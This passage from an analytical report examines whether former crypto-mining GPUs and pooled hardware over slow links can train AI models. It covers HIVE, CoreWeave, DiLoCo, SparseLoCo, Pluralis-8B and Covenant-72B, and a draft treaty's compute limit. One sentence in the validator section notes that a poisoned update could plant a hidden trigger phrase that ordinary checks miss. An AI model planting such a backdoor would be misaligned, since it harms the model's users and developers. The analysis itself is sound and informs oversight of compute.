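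Even so, these cards supplied only 2.8 of HIVE's 6.5 TH/s of Ethereum capacity. The rest presumably came from older or simpler cards, which HIVE did not present as suitable for AI. At 29 to 45 MH/s each, there would have been 80,000 to 130,000 of these. By HIVE's account, perhaps a quarter to a third of its cards were therefore suitable for AI. That is higher than Bitpro's range, but few miners owned professional cards.

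HIVE reported that its gross mining margin fell by 77 per cent, to $3.6 million, in the last quarter of 2022, partly because of the loss of Ethereum mining and lower Bitcoin prices. In 2023 Sharp wrote in the company's newsletter, in *HIVE's Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*, that HIVE had been "transforming our fleet of 38,000 Nvidia GPUs" into cloud infrastructure since the Merge. However, most of the fleet may still have been mining in March 2023. According to the report for that month, 6.5 megawatts of cards were mining at Boden, which would have been enough to run all 38,000 at 171 watts each, a plausible average for these models.

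By mid-2023, renting out cards was bringing in just over $1 million a year. Kilic hoped to reach an annual rate of $15 million by the end of that year and eventually $100 million. HIVE had ordered $6 million worth of servers with room for ten cards each. Assuming a server without cards cost about $15,000, the order would have bought 400 servers, enough to hold 4,000 cards, or about a tenth of the fleet.

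HIVE's later results show how far it fell short. The figures are for its high-performance computing business, which includes AI.

| Year to March | Total revenue | High-performance computing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $114.5 million | $3.4 million | 3% |
| 2025 | $115 million | $10.0 million | 9% |
| 2026 | $297.8 million | $19.5 million | 7% |

The 2024 figures come from Finance Magnates' *Crypto Miner HIVE Sees 8% Revenue Growth, Expands into AI Computing* and the others from HIVE Digital Technologies (2026). If HIVE rented out all 38,000 cards in the year to March 2024, its income from them would work out to about 25 cents per card per day, compared with the $2.30 a day that an RTX 3080 grossed from Ethereum just before the Merge. It is much more likely that most of the cards earned nothing from AI.

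The later growth came mainly from other hardware. HIVE attributes the rise in 2026 to a new cluster of Nvidia H200s, a more recent data-centre accelerator, and to strong demand on the marketplaces where it rents out GPUs. Former mining cards may have contributed to the marketplace income. In June 2026 HIVE had about 5,500 GPUs in its cloud business, including the new ones, so at most about 14 per cent of the 38,000 mining cards could have been among them. HIVE's published results don't give the actual number of former mining cards or their earnings.

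The new chips are worth far more to HIVE. In May 2026 it started up 504 Nvidia B200s in a Bell Canada data centre, at a contract price of $2.90 per chip per hour. It expects them to bring in about $15 million a year, the sum Kilic had once hoped to earn from the converted mining cards.

### The training runs in Paraguay

In March 2026 HIVE Digital Technologies started a small AI cluster in Asunción, Paraguay, for researchers at Columbia University. Three months later the company said that the cluster's A40 cards had matched the performance of H100s, and that the project was a proof of concept for "intercontinental AI training" (*HIVE's Paraguay AI Infrastructure Performance Validated in Columbia University Study*, 2026). Its shares rose by nearly 25 per cent that day (The Block, *HIVE stock surges 25% as Ivy League researchers train neural networks*, 2026).

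The A40s were slower than H100s. A Columbia researcher explains later in the release that the results matched "after normalizing for each hardware's raw performance", for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which means the two types of card reached similar utilisation. The A40 is rated at about 150 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, less than a sixth of the H100's rating, so at equal utilisation an H100 does more than six times as much work in the same time.

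The paper behind the announcement, *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026), is about optimisers, the rules by which training turns errors into changes to a model's parameters. Zhang and Lin prove how many calculations certain optimisers need and test five of them on small language models. Their own method reached almost exactly the same accuracy as the best existing one and took about 2 per cent longer. They thank HIVE's cloud subsidiary, Buzz, for the hardware, three machines with ten A40s each. The paper includes no comparison with H100s.

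Their running times make it possible to check the claim about utilisation. The largest model had 1.39 billion parameters and learned from 5.84 billion tokens in 10.26 hours on one machine. About 730 million of the parameters take part in the main calculations, and each needs about six operations per token:

6 × 0.73 × 10^9 × 5.84 × 10^9 ≈ 2.6 × 10^19 operations

This works out at about 69 trillion FLOP/s per card, or 46 per cent of the A40's rating. That is close to what well-run data centres achieve, so HIVE's narrower claim is believable. Ten H100s at the same utilisation would have finished in about an hour and a half. The run's total was roughly one forty-thousandth of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations.

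"Intercontinental" is also misleading. The researchers in New York sent their code to Paraguay and received the results, as any customer of a distant cloud service does. The Block's *HIVE launches first AI GPU cluster in Paraguay* (2026) describes a cluster in a single data centre, and Zhang and Lin timed their largest model on a single machine. The cards that had to exchange data at every step were therefore in the same machine, and none of that data crossed the slow link between the continents.

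HIVE does not state in its release whether these 30 A40s once mined Ethereum. They may have, since the company owned A40s in 2022 and later bought servers that hold ten cards each. If they did, the experiment shows that a data-centre card can go from mining to training once its owner puts it in a proper server. The Columbia team also spent two months adapting its code to this one type of card, and a pool of mixed gaming cards would need such work for many models of card.

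### Hut 8 and CoreWeave

Hut 8, another Canadian miner, moved even fewer cards. In August 2022 it installed 180 Nvidia GPUs in a data centre in British Columbia. The cards mined Ethereum at first, but Hut 8 had designed the installation so they could later do AI work or render visual effects. Its main Ethereum fleet consisted of mining-only cards with little other use.

PC Gamer reports that Hut 8's high-performance computing business earned about $16.9 million from AI clients. That would be $94,000 for each of 180 cards, several times what such a card costs. Most of the money must have come from something other than the cards, probably from five conventional data centres that Hut 8 bought from the telecoms company TeraGo in January 2022.

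CoreWeave is the most successful company to have come out of Ethereum mining. It began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and mined on graphics cards. In 2019, three years before the Merge, its founders renamed it and started building a business renting computing power to other firms. It bought large numbers of data-centre accelerators from Nvidia and became one of the biggest suppliers to AI developers. Its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, when it had more than 250,000 GPUs.

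CoreWeave's old mining cards can't have contributed much to that growth. The company would have needed a machine like HIVE's for every ten cards, and its largest customers wanted thousands of identical, closely linked chips. Mining gave the founders early experience of running graphics cards in bulk, finding cheap power and borrowing against hardware, and this experience carried over to AI more easily than the cards did.

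### Power contracts and empty land

Bitcoin miners followed a similar path in 2025 and 2026, although they mine with ASICs, which cannot run AI, rather than graphics cards. According to The Block, they are adapting their power contracts and data centres for newly bought GPUs. Core Scientific, an American Bitcoin miner, had already agreed in 2024 to provide space and electricity at its own sites for chips supplied by CoreWeave, an AI company.

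A large grid connection can take years to arrange, so a company that already has one can start earlier than a newcomer. HIVE, for instance, is building a 100-megawatt substation at Yguazú in Paraguay and plans an AI data centre there for the second half of 2027.

The buildings are less useful for AI. HIVE's mining halls in Paraguay are Tier I, the lowest of four reliability grades for data centres. An AI customer can lose days of work if the power fails, while a miner loses only a little income. HIVE is therefore putting up new Tier III buildings for AI, where staff can do maintenance without switching off the equipment. Its 70-megawatt Bitcoin site at Grand Falls in New Brunswick also needs new high-capacity data lines, which mining never required, before it can serve AI customers.

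Miners moving into AI may also struggle to find financing and customers. PC Gamer notes that lenders were left with unwanted mining machines when Bitcoin miners defaulted on their loans, and that many AI customers prefer established suppliers such as Amazon and Microsoft. By 2026 HIVE had overcome at least some of this reluctance. In April it raised $115 million by selling notes that holders can exchange for shares. In June it announced a three-year, $220 million contract with Bell Canada and the AI company Cohere, which it will fulfill using more than 2,300 new Nvidia chips.

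HIVE has bought 25 acres near Toronto for its largest project, a data centre that would draw 320 megawatts and hold more than 100,000 GPUs. The project retains almost nothing from the company's mining days. Its GPUs would have many times the computing power of HIVE's 38,000 mining cards, and they would all be on one site that an inspector could easily find.

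## Making AI training possible over slow links, 2020 to 2025

Ordinary AI training needs fast links between chips, which favours single large sites like the one HIVE is planning near Toronto. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers reduced the data sent between machines enough to train models with billions of parameters over the internet. Their methods waste some computing power, and the waste grows with the number of machines.

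### Where the 5,000 years come from

Epoch AI's 5,000 years for DeepSeek-V3 rest on 235,000 updates, the number in the model's real training run, which used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. At 60 megabits per second, sending 671 billion changes at 32 bits each and receiving as many takes:

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

Multiplying by 235,000 gives about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds down. The estimate excludes computation time. It also assumes that each machine sends and receives data at separate times. Most connections can do both at once, but that would at best halve the total.

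The same arithmetic gives the maximum model size if each exchange is limited to ten minutes. A 60-megabit-per-second connection moves 36 gigabits in that time. At 64 bits per parameter, 32 in each direction, that is enough for about 560 million parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million. Even the small language model in the mining rig example had 7 billion parameters.

Machines can train a model over slow links by exchanging data less often, sending fewer bits each time, or continuing to compute during each exchange. They can also divide the model between them, so that no machine has to exchange all of it.

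### Fewer exchanges

An early approach was to process a very large batch before each update, so that updates were less frequent. In 2021 Michael Diskin, Max Ryabinin and colleagues described a run in which 40 participants used this approach to train a small Bengali language model together. The machines still applied every update in step. Increasing the batch size helps only up to a point, because a model learns less from each token once the batches become too large.

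DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets the copies of the model drift apart for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed it at Google DeepMind from methods for training on data that stays on people's own devices. Each node, which can be one machine or several closely linked ones, holds a full copy of the model. A round goes as follows:

1. Every node starts from the same shared model.
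2. Each node trains its copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones, which gives the total change it made during the round.
4. The nodes average these changes and apply the average to the shared model. The result is the starting point for the next round.

In the last step, the nodes also add momentum, a share of the average changes from earlier rounds, so that changes in a consistent direction build up. Momentum matters a good deal, since Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues found in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) that leaving it out raised the loss (the model's prediction error on new text) from 2.76 to 2.87.

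Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on eight nodes that exchanged their changes every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, another score for prediction error where lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary synchronised training, which used the same data and computation but exchanged data 500 times as often. A single node that ran for eight times as long did best, with 14.72. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. But the model had just 150 million parameters, and the nodes started from a copy that had already been through 24,000 steps of ordinary training.

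With 500 steps between exchanges, DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 updates would need only 470 exchanges, and the 5,000 years would shrink to about 11, which is still far too long. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) used simulations to estimate the connection speed each node would need to spend half its time calculating. For a model of this size, they got 324 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 1.7 gigabits per second with 300 steps between exchanges. A business connection could provide the second speed, but it is 28 times the speed Epoch AI assumed for a home.

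### Smaller messages

Most of the changes that a node makes in one round are small. SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues introduced, sends only the largest ones, rounds them to very few bits and carries the remainder forward. For node number r, the updates are:

- Δ_r = θ − θ_r
- s_r = Q(Top-k(β × e_r + Δ_r))
- new e_r = β × e_r + Δ_r − s_r
- new θ = θ − α × (average of s_r over all nodes)

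Here θ is the shared model at the start of the round, θ_r is the node's own copy after its local steps, and Δ_r is the change between them. The remainder from earlier rounds is e_r, and β, which Sarfi and colleagues set to 0.95, makes old remainders fade slowly. Top-k keeps the k values largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Q rounds each kept value to one of four levels, which takes two bits. The node sends the result, s_r. The last line applies the average of the messages, with α setting the step size.

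A node that carries over its unsent changes eventually sends those that are small but persistent. Suppose a model has three parameters, and a node may send only one value per round. In the first round its changes are 8, 3 and −1. It sends the 8 and keeps 3 and −1 as its remainder. In the second round its changes are 2, 3 and −1. Adding 95 per cent of the remainder gives 2, 5.85 and −1.95, so the node sends the second value, which is now the largest.

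The method divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096. To train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) kept 64 values per block. Each value needs 2 bits, plus 12 for its position in the block, so a block takes 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Rounding the values further would save little, because positions take up most of the message, and it would make the model much worse. In a test by Sarfi and colleagues, the loss was 2.70 with two bits per value, the same as with 32, but 4.79 with one bit.

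In their main comparison, Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 512 million parameters on eight nodes, which exchanged changes every 15 steps and sent only the largest values, about 3 per cent of the total. The messages added up to 2.8 gigabytes over the whole run, compared with about 2,500 gigabytes for ordinary training. The loss was 2.70, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. DiLoCo, which sent every value, did worse at 2.76. Choosing the 3 per cent at random gave a loss of 2.98, so the nodes have to pick the largest changes. Sarfi and colleagues think the unsent remainder acts as momentum, and that leaving out small changes may stop the nodes' updates from interfering with one another.

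By Epoch AI's method, 146-fold compression and an exchange every 30 steps, the interval used for Covenant-72B, would reduce DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 years to about 15 months. This estimate is too low for a large pool because it includes only one message in each direction. In Covenant-72B, every node downloads all the other nodes' messages and does the averaging itself, so the amount it downloads grows with the number of nodes.

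This makes it hard to explain the average of 70 seconds that Lidin and colleagues report for the whole exchange. By the count above, a message for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, so with 20 nodes each has to download 37 gigabytes per round. That takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, the limit they give. The reported time would roughly fit a limit of 500 mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times as fast and well beyond most home connections. Nodes could avoid these downloads if someone ran a server that added up the messages and sent out one total.

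### Exchanging in the background

Nodes can also keep training while they exchange parameters one group at a time, a method described in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that this method, local steps and 4-bit numbers together cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100.

The gain from overlap alone is smaller. The nodes training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, calculated for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7, so they were idle for 16 per cent of the time. Running the whole exchange during the calculation would recover that time. Alternatively, the organisers could train a larger model over the same connections. Epoch AI reckons that a model n times as large would need n times as long for each exchange. Its developers would also use a much larger cluster, which would shorten the calculation between exchanges by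 a factor of n^0.7. The two times become equal when 7 × n = 38 ÷ n^0.7, which gives a model about 2.7 times as large.

Overlapping training with communication creates a new problem, because the node's parameters have changed by the time the average arrives. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis solved it by treating the average as a correction. Suppose a node sends off a parameter when its value is 1.00, and the average over all nodes is 0.96. By the time the average arrives, local training has moved the parameter to 1.03. Overwriting it with 0.96 would erase that progress, so the node instead adds the difference between the average and the value it sent, −0.04, and gets 0.99.

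Pluralis's system averages the parameters themselves, which change slowly enough that a slightly old average is still useful. In ordinary training, machines average the changes calculated for a single step, which can be quite different one step later. The Pluralis nodes also exchange only 5 per cent of the parameters at a time, once every 20 steps, so each parameter is exchanged once every 400 steps.

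### Dividing the model among small machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo reduce traffic but not the memory each node needs. Every node must hold the whole model, at the usual 16 bytes per parameter. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can therefore train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, unless it keeps some of the data in the computer's main memory. For DeepSeek-V3, a node would need 10.7 terabytes, the combined memory of 134 H100s, which is far more hardware than anyone would run on a home broadband line.

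Learning@home, which Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev published in 2020, split the model itself across volunteers' machines. It used a mixture of experts, a model made of many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. Each machine held some of these experts, so losing a machine meant losing only part of the model. In 2023 Ryabinin and colleagues published SWARM, which applies pipeline parallelism to unreliable machines. Several machines hold each group of layers, and each portion of data goes to whichever is available. Avraham and colleagues use a similar scheme that sends more work to faster machines and skips those that have stopped responding.

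SWARM Parallelism pointed out that pipelines suit large models, and called this effect the square-cube law. The data passed from one group of layers to the next grows in proportion to the model's width, the number of values that describe each token inside it. The calculation within a layer grows with the square of the width. For example, four layers with a width of 5,120 have about 1.26 billion parameters. For a text of 4,096 tokens, they do about 10 trillion operations and pass on 671 megabits. Doubling the width raises these figures to 41 trillion operations and 1,342 megabits. The machine then does twice as much calculation per megabit sent, so a slow connection holds it up less.

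Avraham and colleagues use this argument to predict that their system will work better for larger models. The prediction depends on the machines having spare memory, because doubling the width also quadruples the parameters in those four layers. A full card that held four layers could then hold only one. It would do the same amount of calculation as before but pass on twice as much data, so for a pool of cards with fixed memory, the advantage eventually becomes a disadvantage.

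Even in a large model, 671 megabits is too much for a home connection. Sending that much takes 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second and 17 seconds at 39 megabits per second, the average upload speed that SpeedOf.Me reports. In Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that Pluralis trained in 2026, contributors' cards typically needed 0.28 seconds to process one portion of data. Without compression, the cards would have been idle most of the time.

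Pluralis uses a method called subspace compression. Inside a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and this total is what one machine passes to the next. Pluralis restricts every layer so that its output can vary in only about 51 directions, out of a possible 5,120. The total can then vary only in those directions too, apart from a fixed part that both machines already know. It is like reporting the position of a train on a straight track. Anyone who knows the track needs only one number, the distance travelled, to work out latitude, longitude and height. The sending machine calculates:

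message = (X − F) × U

X is the running total, with one row of 5,120 values for each of the 4,096 tokens. F is the fixed part, and U is a table of the permitted directions. The message has about 51 values per token, and the receiver uses U and F to reconstruct X exactly. This reduces the data sent from 671 megabits to about 6.7, which takes 0.03 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second and 0.17 seconds at 39.

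No information is lost in transmission, but a model whose layers can vary in only 51 directions may learn less than an unrestricted one. Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B with a run in a data centre and found only a small difference in loss. Both runs had the same restriction, so the comparison does not measure its effect.

Developers can combine the two approaches. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each group of layers in a pipeline, so each machine exchanges compressed changes only for the layers it holds.

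### What each extra node costs

When nodes train separately between exchanges, some of their work overlaps or conflicts, and adding nodes wastes more of it. Charles and colleagues measured this with one to eight nodes and models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. They kept the total amount of training text the same, so each node got less text as the number of nodes grew. For the largest model, the loss was 2.317 with one node and 2.351 with eight. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, which means eight nodes need 1.5 times as much compute to match one.

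Epoch AI extrapolates this to 10,000 nodes and gets a sixfold penalty. Going from 1 node to 8 is one eightfold increase, and going from 1 to 10,000 is about 4.4 of them, since 8^4.4 is roughly 10,000. If each one multiplies the penalty by 1.5, the total is 1.5^4.4, or about 6.

The factor changes noticeably with the method of calculation. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, with N for the number of parameters and M for the number of nodes:

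loss = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

By this formula, training on eight nodes raises the loss by 2.4 per cent, and a model would have to be 28 per cent larger to make up for it. Larger models also need proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the larger model would need 1.6 times as much compute. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.5, but at 10,000 nodes the formula gives a factor of nearly nine, compared with Epoch AI's six.

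Neither figure is well supported, because 10,000 is 1,250 times the largest number of nodes that Charles and colleagues tried. They also tested three other formulas, and all three predicted the results for their 2.4-billion-parameter models better than this one. The best of them includes the number of nodes in the exponent of N, and nobody could sensibly apply it to 10,000 nodes.

The true penalty might be smaller for large models. With eight nodes, the loss was 3.9 per cent above that of ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 per cent above it at 2.4 billion. This trend may not continue, because with four nodes the gap was about 0.3 per cent at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues had tuned the settings for the two larger models less thoroughly, which may partly explain why the gap did not shrink.

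Other experiments suggest that infrequent exchanges could waste much more compute. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model on 32 nodes that exchanged updates every 50 steps. The loss was 2.93 with DiLoCo and 2.88 at best with SparseLoCo, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. In Charles and colleagues' results, a gap as large as DiLoCo's 0.24 separates a model with 550 million parameters from one with about 230 million, which takes roughly a sixth of the compute to train. By this rough comparison, DiLoCo on 32 nodes used about six times the compute that ordinary training would need for the same loss, and SparseLoCo about four times. Epoch AI's sixfold figure was for 10,000 nodes. The model was small and its training short, so the nodes made few exchanges, and a longer run would probably do better.

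Douillard and colleagues trained on up to 64 nodes. Every node ran the same number of steps, so 64 nodes processed eight times as much text as eight nodes did. Perplexity improved only from 15.02 with eight nodes to 14.96 with 64, so nearly all the extra computation was wasted.

Using more nodes also makes exchanges more frequent. By another of Charles and colleagues' formulas, the best total batch for 10,000 nodes is only 23 times as large as for one. Each node would therefore process less than 1/400 as much data per step as a single node working alone, and would finish its 30 or 500 local steps much sooner. The messages would stay the same size, so the nodes would spend far more of their time waiting for them.

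When Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B, the last group of layers slowed down the whole run. Avraham and colleagues did not add machines to the 16 that already held it, because they judged that more copies would drift apart and that this would hurt learning more than the extra speed would help.

The sixfold figure is therefore little more than a guess for a pool of 10,000 nodes. The evidence is much better for pools of 8 to 20 powerful nodes, where the loss is modest. Twenty servers with eight data-centre chips each are far better for training a model than thousands of gaming computers with the same total speed.

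### Reinforcement learning and generated text

Reinforcement learning requires machines to exchange much less data, because most of the work is running the model. Scattered machines run it and send in its attempts at tasks, and a smaller group of well-connected machines uses the scores of those attempts to update the model. The scattered machines never have to contact one another.

The messages they send are small. An attempt of 10,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, is about 40 kilobytes, which a home connection uploads in a hundredth of a second. Downloading the model takes much longer. A model with 32 billion parameters fills 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which takes an hour and a half to download at 92 megabits per second, the average download speed SpeedOf.Me reports. If the central machines update the model every 20 minutes, each copy is more than four updates old before the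 machine can use it. This is near the upper end of the two to five updates that Epoch AI calls common, so home connections are barely fast enough for a model of this size.

Making the attempts also takes up most of the hardware's time, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading parameters from memory. Learning from the attempts takes fewer chip-hours, even though calculating an update needs about twice as many operations per token as running the model.

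Developers can shift the balance further by discarding attempts that teach the model nothing. The usual method compares attempts at the same problem. If 4 out of 16 are correct, the model can learn what set those four apart. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model can't learn from the comparison, so developers discard the group. Discarding more groups means that each update requires more attempts, which scattered machines can make. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 reinforcement learning run, the machines making attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

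Generating training data is easier still, because the model does not change. Each machine downloads it once and can then produce text for weeks, much as a volunteer's computer processed work units for SETI@home. Machines too small for the whole model can each hold part of it and work together as a pipeline, as in the start-up Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project.

Both kinds of work need a capable model to start from. INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and released for anyone to download.

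## Open training runs on pooled hardware, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026 several start-ups used these methods for pretraining, or training a model from scratch on a large amount of text. The draft treaty would ban training that uses more than 10^24 operations. The largest run, Covenant-72B, used just under half that number, and Pluralis-8B, which relied on much smaller machines, used about 3 per cent of it.

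| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware at work | Open to anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | No |
| Covenant-72B | Finished by March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 135 B200s | Yes |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s | No |
| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 100 mixed cards | Yes, for part of the model |

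The totals for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B assume six operations per parameter for each token.

### Runs by invitation

Prime Intellect approved every participant in INTELLECT-1. At its peak the run had 14 nodes with eight H100s each. Epoch AI estimates that the finished model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that took a similar amount of computation to train.

Nous Research, another start-up, also chose the participants for Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. By the usual formula, its first run took almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. But when Lidin and colleagues tested the model, while it was still being trained, it scored only 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

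More than 800 nodes contributed to INTELLECT-2, but most only generated attempts for reinforcement learning, so the number is better evidence about pooling hardware for independent tasks than for pretraining. For INTELLECT-3, a larger project that also included reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect went back to centralised hardware.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI let anyone with the right equipment join its run. It coordinated the participants, called peers, through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency, TAO.

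Few people had the equipment to join, because each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-centre chips rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100. Eight B200s have the capacity of about 18 H100s, so under the draft treaty each peer would have had to be in a declared facility. Steffen Cruz of Macrocosmos, which is developing a rival system, puts the rental price at about $50 an hour. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that such a run is permissionless only in a technical sense, because almost nobody can join.

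Few of the participants' servers can have been in homes, because a server with eight B200 GPUs draws more than 10 kilowatts. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), from a company that sells blockchain services, nevertheless describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections.

Lidin and colleagues allowed at most 20 peers to contribute to each update. On average, 24.4 peers submitted work and 16.9 had it accepted, so about 135 B200s were contributing, with a combined rated speed equal to some 300 H100s. At least 70 different peers took part over the run. Turnout was lower than the organisers had planned for, and partway through they had to extend the training schedule by 13,500 steps to reach the intended number of tokens.

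A round consisted of 20 minutes of calculation and, on average, 70 seconds of exchange. Lidin and colleagues therefore report a utilisation of 94.5 per cent, but this is the share of time spent calculating, not the share of the chips' rated speed. Their settings make it possible to estimate the latter. In each round, a peer trained on 30 batches of 192 texts, each 2,048 tokens long, for a total of 11.8 million tokens:

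6 × 72 × 10^9 × 11.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5.1 × 10^18 operations

That averages about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s over 21 minutes, or 22 per cent of the rated 16-bit speed of eight B200s. Nearly a third of the submitted work went unused, so the useful share for all active peers was closer to 15 per cent.

At that rate the run needed about 80 days, and the peers whose work counted had a combined speed of roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. In December 2025, during training, Epoch AI gave the network's effective throughput as 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That figure is 13 times as high and close to the combined rated 8-bit speed of all the active peers' chips, so it looks more like a theoretical maximum.

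Cruz also points out that a single peer could have trained the model, because eight B200s have enough memory to hold all of it. Pooling only saved time, but it saved a lot, since one peer would have needed almost four years.

### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues ran the same seven tests on Covenant-72B, two earlier models trained on pooled hardware, and three models trained in data centres. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of them. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

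| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Pooled | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Pooled | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Pooled | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
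| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B beat K2, an openly documented research model, on three of the seven tests and Meta's Llama 2 70B on two. Training it took only about 57 per cent as much computation as training Llama 2 70B.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow links, because the models learned from different texts. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at selecting training data. Covenant AI also ended its training run with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics. This improved results on harder tests and slightly worsened them on some easier ones. A fair test would train the same model on the same data in one data centre, which would cost about as much as the original run.

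Covenant-72B clearly works, though it was some way behind the best models of its time. According to *ImportAI 449*, users would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it dated in 2026.

### Scoring each update

An open run needs protection against participants who send in bad updates, whether by mistake or to collect the reward without doing the work. BOINC's method of sending the same job to two machines would double the computation needed for training. Covenant AI instead used Gauntlet, in which a program called a validator tests whether an update improves the model.

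The validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies one peer's update and measures the loss again. If one peer's update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.496 and another's raises it from 2.500 to 2.503, the first peer gets a good score and the second a bad one. This takes far less computation than repeating the peer's 20 minutes of training. To save more time, the validator tests only some of the peers in each round and keeps a running rating of each one, similar to a chess rating.

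A peer could still copy someone else's update instead of training. To detect this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the training text, and the validator compares how much the peer's update improves the model on that portion and on other text. A peer that trained on its own portion should improve the model at least as much there as elsewhere, so an update that helps more on the other text earns the peer a negative score.

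The validator also runs quick checks on every peer, such as whether its copy of the model is up to date. Before averaging the updates, the software adjusts the size of each one relative to the median, so that a peer can't dominate the result by sending very large changes.

These checks are better at catching useless work than subtle sabotage. An update that lowers the loss on ordinary text could also train the model to misbehave when its input contains a rare phrase, and a small random sample would probably not reveal this.

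Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter training run to the public in June 2025. Cruz reports that it collapsed almost immediately because of overload and deliberate attacks. The company went back to a model a tenth of the size and spent months on experiments before it tried another large run.

### Who could join Pluralis-8B

Pluralis wanted to show that a pool could train a model without data-centre machines. It split the model into seven groups of layers, called stages. Contributors could join the five middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last itself.

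Avraham and colleagues restricted entry mainly to cards they classify as consumer models. The table compares their minimum requirements with a typical contributor's machine and an Ethereum mining rig.

| | Minimum | Typical contributor | Typical mining rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per card | 24 GB | About 50 GB (average) | 8 GB |
| Main memory | 80 GB | 504 GB (median) | 4 to 8 GB for six cards |
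| Download speed | 200 Mbit/s | 703 Mbit/s (median) | Often a home connection, averaging 92 Mbit/s |
| Latency | At most 80 ms | 28 ms (median) | About 35 ms on a home connection |

The rig meets only the latency requirement. It falls furthest short on main memory, because Pluralis's software keeps a precise copy of the stage's parameters there, along with the running averages that training needs. If each of the rig's six cards joined as a separate node, the rig would need 480 gigabytes of main memory.

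Few graphics cards from the years of Ethereum mining have 24 gigabytes of onboard memory, and none of the 330 contributor nodes used a card from that period. Gaming cards, all RTX 4090s or 5090s, made up 55 per cent of the total. Another 22 per cent were L40S data-centre cards, and the rest were RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. All five models went on sale after the Merge ended Ethereum mining.

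The share of gaming cards also fell during the run. By late June they made up about 40 per cent of the cards connected at any one time, and the L40S had become the most common model. Gaming computers rarely have more than 64 gigabytes of main memory, so a median of 504 gigabytes suggests that many contributors were using servers, either rented or belonging to an employer. Some of these servers may have held several cards and reported their full memory for each. Even so, calling the pool "consumer hardware" overstates the share of consumer machines in it.

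### Forty H100s

Over a 10,000-step stretch when the run was fastest, the pool had a rated 16-bit speed of 39,749 trillion FLOP/s. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion, so the pool was equivalent to about 40 H100s.

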